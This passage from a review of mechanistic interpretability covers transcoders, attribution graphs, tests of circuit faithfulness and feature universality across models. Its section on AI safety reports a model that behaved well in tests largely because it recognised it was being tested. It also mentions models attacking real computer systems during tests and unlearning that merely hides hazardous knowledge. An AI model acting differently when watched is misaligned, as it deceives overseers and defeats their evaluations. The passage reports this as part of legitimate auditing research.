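A whole MLP layer does so many things that knowing its place in a circuit explains little. In 2025, Anthropic researchers published *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which use transcoders to make features the nodes again. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder receives the input to an MLP layer and learns to reproduce the layer's output, so it can replace the layer in the calculation. Like an SAE, it uses a long list of features, few of which are active at a time. In Anthropic's version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

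An attribution graph describes the model's calculation on a single prompt. The researchers hold the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model, and add a correction for whatever the transcoders get wrong, so that the output is exactly the original one. With attention held fixed, each active feature adds a definite amount to the input of a later one:

strength of link = activation of the earlier feature × virtual weight between the two

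The researchers then remove weak links and group related features by hand.

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and "capital" activates features that promote the name of a capital. Both groups activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses the Texas features, so the model appears to combine two-step reasoning with a plain association.

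Because the transcoders replace the model's own layers, the graph is only a hypothesis about the model. The researchers tested it by intervening on the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and added California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This result would be hard to explain if the model had simply memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

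The researchers found the graphs satisfactorily informative for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in these cases, the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. The correction terms have no interpretation, and a graph that contains only active features can't show that the model got an answer because some other feature was inactive. The largest omission comes from holding attention fixed. The graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why a head attended there, which is most of what there is to explain about an induction head. nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, tries to explain attention in GPT-2 with separate transcoders for queries and keys, which reconstruct a layer's attention from roughly 10 to 20 active features per token.

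Transcoders may not be necessary. inneratom-ai, though critical of Goodfire's claims about neurons, credit researchers at the non-profit laboratory Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits made of plain neurons can be both sparse and faithful. In that work, Arora and colleagues controlled a model's subject–verb agreement with a circuit of around 100 neurons. They also studied the task of naming the capital of the state a city is in, and found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as going from the city to the state. Steering these neurons changed the answer. Because neurons are part of the model itself, a circuit built from them needs no correction for the errors of a substitute such as a transcoder.

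### How far to trust a circuit

Knowing which parts of a model are necessary for a task can reveal little about how the model performs it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore propose two further tests. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts matter across examples of a task, and it should be specific to that task. They studied six tasks, including addition, identifying indirect objects and school science questions, in five models of two to four billion parameters. For each example, they selected the 10% of parts with the highest importance scores. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of its examples. The ranges below come from two automated methods for discovering circuits.

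| | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's parts that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 78.4–88.6% | 3.9–4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7–5.4 points | 26.8–29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks were therefore consistent but hardly specific, while the reverse was true of circuits of neurons. Li and Subramani tried SAE features in one model, and these behaved much like neurons.

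The size of the parts explains some of this. Of the 234 heads and blocks in Gemma 2 2B, 26 are MLP blocks. One of the methods produced circuits for the Gemma models made almost entirely of MLP blocks. A circuit of about 23 such blocks includes most of the model's MLP computation, so ablating it would damage performance on nearly any task. This criticism applies less to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, since it consists of heads at particular positions whose functions they tested separately. If neurons represent specific content, some inconsistency among them is expected, because a question about volcanoes needs different knowledge from a question about magnets.

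Li and Subramani also consider a more favourable reading, in which models generalise better because they reuse general-purpose components across tasks. Earlier work found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's indirect-object circuit are also used in a task about the colours of objects, and took this as evidence that the two tasks share an algorithm. That inference is now weaker, because a component can appear in both circuits just by being necessary for everything the model does.

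More worryingly, in their results the two methods' circuits of heads and blocks for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no parts in common) to 1 (identical). The circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The choice of method could therefore affect the circuit more than the choice of task did.

In 2025 Méloux and colleagues examined networks small enough that they could list every candidate circuit. They found many circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, and several possible interpretations of a single circuit. More than one of these circuits may be correct, since a network with backup parts has several ways to reach an answer. But a high faithfulness score can't establish that a circuit is *the* mechanism.

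Patching can also create an effect that was not there, if researchers patch a direction instead of a whole part. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* calls this an interpretability illusion. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 for sentences of one kind and −1 for sentences of another, but no later part of the model uses it. The second would change the output if it were active, but it is always 0. A researcher takes a sentence with activations (−1, 0) and replaces its component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with that of a sentence with activations (1, 0). The result is (0, 1), so the second neuron is now active and the output changes. The model therefore seems to use the diagonal to distinguish the two kinds of sentence, although it never does. The paper reports a direction of this kind in one of GPT-2 small's MLP layers, on the indirect-object task.

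Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases found in practice came from how the directions were trained and evaluated. The problem does not affect studies that patch a head's entire output. In the example, patching both neurons gives (1, 0), which leaves the output unchanged.

### What circuits offer AI safety

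The 2021 framework compared its aim to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes the hope behind it of explaining the safety problems of current models and perhaps anticipating those of future models. Anyone with such source code could audit a model part by part. The circuits found so far are far from allowing this. The indirect-object circuit covers one type of sentence in a small model, and researchers have to build a new attribution graph for every prompt.

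In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that the team was disappointed by progress in this work, including its own, and that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over many steps and reason at length. The obstacles it lists include superposition, the persistent errors of learned dictionaries, and the self-repair that spoils ablation experiments. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, tries the simplest methods first, and measures its progress on concrete tasks.

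Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had fallen to 0%, but largely because it recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this without needing to know the circuit, using a direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

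Google DeepMind's interpretability team treats ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, was blunter in an interview with Robert Wiblin, who summarized it as saying that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. One reader objected in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that scientists can rarely say in advance how a breakthrough will be useful, and that Newton or Darwin could not have done so. Another answered that most progress comes from incremental work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more narrowly that if interpretability must compete on practical tasks with methods that ignore a model's internals, the research that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not it produced understanding. That risk is real, though the team also accepts tasks that test understanding directly, such as finding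 a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

Anthropic's team, which did much of the work on induction heads and attribution graphs, has also moved away from its long-term programme. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that over the past year the team had turned towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to detect misaligned intentions that a model doesn't put into words and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. Lindsey attributes the change to urgent needs. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so reading what a model writes may catch fewer problems. Investigators also needed to know what models had been "thinking" when they attacked real computer systems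 during tests.

Even this more modest aim is unproven in general. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and found it unclear whether current methods are adequate for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly. Cammarata, by contrast, thinks the outlook for reverse-engineering is better than it has been for years, and wants AI agents to study neurons and circuits directly and at scale. Early results suggest this could help with audits. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

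## Whether different models learn the same features and circuits

Researchers spent months studying the curve detectors of a single 2014 network. How much that work helps explain other networks depends on the third claim, universality. Olah and colleagues thought that the form of circuits research should depend on whether this claim is true. If it held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it for every model. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year.

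Barez and colleagues distinguish two versions of the claim. Weak universality means that models converge on the same algorithms or patterns of computation, even if they encode them differently. Strong universality means that the internal representations themselves converge.

### Vision models and the visual cortex

Olah and colleagues showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image classifiers: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They had also seen a couple of low-level features form in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet.

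"Zoom In" calls its evidence for universality anecdotal because it falls short of the paper's own standard. Earlier studies had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but correlated neurons can still be different features. For example, a fur detector and a dog-body detector will often fire on the same photographs. Meeting the standard would require describing several features in detail and showing that these same features, not merely correlated ones, form in many models. It would also require finding matching features across several layers of each model and showing that the same pattern of weights connects them.

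Other studies of vision models suggest that early layers are more similar across models than late ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reviews several of them. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi joined the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a small trained layer, and found that early layers were more interchangeable. In 2023 Dravid and colleagues found "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same pattern in a range of vision models. Neither study compared the weights between matching features, so the second half of the standard remains unmet.

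Some similarities between networks come from their architecture. The Distill researchers described two of these in 2021. In branch specialization, related features gather in the same branch of a layer that splits into parallel parts. For example, AlexNet's designers divided its early layers between two graphics processors, and one half of the first layer learned mainly black-and-white edge filters while the other learned mainly colour filters.

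In networks that end by averaging each neuron's activations over the whole image, the weights of the last convolutional layer form horizontal stripes, a pattern called weight banding. AlexNet, which doesn't do this averaging, lacks the stripes. When researchers rotated the training images by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical. They suspected that the stripes preserve information about vertical position that the averaging would otherwise destroy. Two networks can therefore share a structure because they share an architecture, so similarities between networks with different architectures are better evidence for universality.

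A more distant comparison is between artificial networks and brains. Olah and colleagues wrote that finding a feature first in an artificial network and then in a brain would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Curve detectors could not provide this evidence because, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* points out, biologists already knew of them in the animal visual cortex. Some neuroscientists suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

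There is now a close parallel in mice. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) showed mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex. They trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses and used it to generate images that differed as much as possible but should all strongly excite the same neuron. When shown to the same mice, these images evoked on average 75% of the response to the neuron's single best image, fairly close to the predicted 85%.

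In many of the neurons, one part of the field of view responded best to a fixed pattern, and a second part responded to a texture however it was shifted. In about three-quarters of a random sample, the second part also responded best to finer detail than the first. Ding and colleagues write that this "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors of artificial networks, and suggest that both serve to find object boundaries.

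The resemblance is more impressive because the method did not presuppose such a feature. But the match is inexact, since the mouse neurons are defined by a tolerance for shifts on one side. The researchers also tested the preference for boundaries between fine and coarse patterns only on their model of the neurons, and they did not study primates. The essay's prediction has come true in that a similar feature was found, but nobody has shown that a similar circuit produces it.

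### What varies when a network learns to add

Researchers can apply a stricter test to networks small enough to understand almost completely. The standard example is modular addition, in which a network receives two numbers a and b and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer did this for p = 113.

The network first turns each input into sines and cosines at a few frequencies k, which places the number on a circle. With w = 2πk/p, it then combines the inputs according to two trigonometric identities:

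cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

A third identity compares the result with each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score for c is, apart from the weight each frequency receives, the sum over the chosen frequencies:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

When p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the sum is 9, so the right answer is 2 modulo 7. For c = 2, a + b − c is 7, every angle is a whole number of turns, and every cosine equals 1, its maximum. With the frequency k = 1 alone, the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 each score 0.62, close to the right answer's score of 1. With k = 1, 2 and 3 together, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −½. Several frequencies therefore separate the right answer from the wrong ones much more clearly than one does.

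Because 113 is prime, any whole-number frequency from 1 to 56 would identify the right answer. The network needs only a few, and which ones it learns depends on its random starting values. So two networks can use the same algorithm with no frequencies in common. In that case, a neuron that tracks one frequency in the first network has no exact counterpart in the second.

The algorithm can vary too. Zhong and colleagues called Nanda's version the "clock" and in 2023 described an alternative, the "pizza". A pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint lies on the line through the centre at half the angle of a + b, at a distance of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre. The network can compute the sum from that line. But when the two points are nearly opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and the signal is weak, so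 other frequencies have to compensate. Small changes in a network's settings or starting values could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks ran several algorithms in parallel.

McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that these are variants of a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and together the frequencies leave only one. They found this pattern in both transformers and multilayer perceptrons.

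Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had extended the question in 2023 to other group operations, such as carrying out one rearrangement of five objects after another. Mathematicians can represent each element g of a group by a matrix ρ(g), so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. The proposed algorithm scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹

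The trace is largest when c is the right answer, because the matrix product is then the identity matrix. In the special case of modular addition, the matrices rotate a circle and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

All of their networks seemed to use solutions from this family, but the choice and number of representations varied between training runs, even with the same architecture. This supports weak universality and counts against the strong version.

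Researchers also disagreed about the shared family. Stander and colleagues examined similar networks and explained them through cosets, which are shifted copies of a subgroup. In 2024 Wu and colleagues proposed an account that covers both descriptions and tested it by turning it into mathematical proofs of the networks' accuracy. For 45% of their networks, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. Whether two networks "use the same algorithm" therefore depends partly on how abstractly researchers describe the algorithm, and a more abstract description reveals less about a particular network's weights.

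### Neurons and dictionary features in language models

Induction heads, which recur in many transformers, are the best-known case of a shared circuit. Single neurons recur much less. In 2024 Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting values and other random choices in training. They correlated the activations of every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens and found that only 1–5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other models. Most of these universal neurons had a clear meaning, such as a position in the text or a particular preceding token.

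The figure is compatible with shared features, because two models could spread the same feature over different combinations of neurons. It is harder to reconcile with the recent argument that neurons are the natural units of language models. If most neurons have one main function and few recur, then each model divides up its subject matter differently, and researchers would have to catalogue neurons afresh after every training run.

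Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let researchers compare combinations of neurons across models. In 2024, Lan and colleagues paired SAE features from different language models by how closely their activations correlated. The paired features were arranged relative to one another more similarly across models than randomly paired features were, especially in the middle layers. This is evidence that the models arrange features similarly, but not that they learn all the same features.

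Some of the differences come from the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) used to find features. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 features each on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and about 30% of the features were shared. A mismatch between SAEs trained on two different models is therefore not enough to show that the models differ.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) proposes that much of the apparent difference between models is due to rotation. A transformer's design doesn't require two training runs to use the same axes in the residual stream. McCann trained SAEs on nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, that differed in their seeds. An SAE from one copy reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than always predicting their average would have. McCann then used a single batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned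 the two models. After this rotation, the same SAE explained 85–99% of the variance in the other model's activations. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

That recovery is weaker evidence of shared features than it appears, because an SAE can reconstruct data well even if the data contain none of the model's features. In McCann's smaller test model, the SAE also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A better test is whether a feature fires on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, depending on the layer.

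Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the proposal. In the middle layers, at least 99% of dictionary directions had a reasonably close match in another copy's dictionary before any rotation was applied. If the copies differed by a random rotation in 512 dimensions, almost every direction would be nearly perpendicular to its original, and the dictionaries would hardly match. The match may come from how the SAEs were trained rather than from the models. The experiments make it plausible that rotation accounts for part of the difference between models, but not that the features are otherwise the same.

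Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare the algorithms two models use for a task without first describing them. They make variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They check whether a variant's representations are closer to those of its original or to those of the other model. The two models score 1 if the variant is equally likely to be closer to either, and 0 if it is always closer to its original.

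Sun and Toneva first tried the method on a task with known answers, using transformers they had programmed to detect permutations with different algorithms. Four algorithms sorted the numbers and two counted them. Pairs of different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of one sorting and one counting algorithm scored 0.01.

On the task of identifying the indirect object, models from the same family scored an average of 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other, but a GPT-2 model and a Pythia model scored only 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found one circuit in GPT-2 models of two sizes and a different one in Pythia models. Circuits may therefore transfer between sizes of a model more easily than between families. However, the method requires someone to find the circuit first. Models in a family also share training data and design, which could make their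 representations similar for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues made a broader claim in 2024, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They proposed that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world. One argument for convergence is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the set of representations a model can use. Another is that larger models are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one.

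To compare a vision model with a language model, they used 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair i, the vision model gives the k images nearest to the image, and the language model gives the k captions nearest to the caption. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all pairs:

score(i) = |N_vision(i) ∩ N_language(i)| / k

With k = 10, unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model predicted text, the more closely it aligned with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on many tasks were more alike than those that did poorly.

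Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that a model's size can inflate the similarity scores in such comparisons. Some measures give wide models a positive score even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the image–caption pairs and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

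For linear CKA, a common measure of overall similarity, the correlation between alignment and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. The models' representations became more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis of shared neighbourhoods.

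Even those neighbourhoods may reflect only broad categories. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with more items. Among 1,024 items, a query about a car may have only one other car to match, so both models pick it. Among millions, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model might pick a caption about the same make. As the collection grew from 1,024 to 15 million items, the score for one vision model and one language model with k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62. When k grew in proportion to the collection, the score for images and text also stayed stable, which is consistent with the models agreeing only on broad categories.

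Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models. Newer models did not continue the 2024 trend when ability was measured on reasoning benchmarks, but the trend partly continued on two of the original measures of language ability. More detailed captions improved the agreement with vision models, but the gain levelled off at 100–250 words, so missing detail in the captions can explain only part of the gap.

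Other tests found limits to convergence. Koepke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, in which alignment depended on how much information two kinds of data share. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that alignment across 204 pairs of models weakened substantially as the measure required closer numerical agreement. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) is more favourable to convergence. In models that predict how an environment will change, a simple mapping between the representations of several good models preserved their ability to plan, though architecture limited the effect.

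Even a perfect neighbour score would not show that two models share neurons. Suppose one model represents a dog as (1, 0) and a cat as (0, 1), while another represents them as (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The second pair is the first rotated by 45 degrees, which leaves all distances unchanged. But the first model has a neuron that fires only for dogs, and the second has a neuron that responds equally to both animals. If features are directions, each direction in the first model has a rotated counterpart in the second, but the score does not show which directions later layers use.

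It also leaves out the weights. A network that has memorised a table of sums and one that computes them with cosines could pass identical activations to their final layer. Conversely, Koepke and colleagues cite studies from 2025 which found that models can agree in function while their representations are misaligned.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds a philosophical objection called the disjunction problem, which is that such measures can't determine whether a model represents dogs or, say, "dogs or anything else with fur". Olah and colleagues had the same worry about correlated neurons. The 2026 paper suggests a more active analysis based on tasks. For circuits, this could mean editing matching weights in two models and checking whether the same behaviour changes in both.
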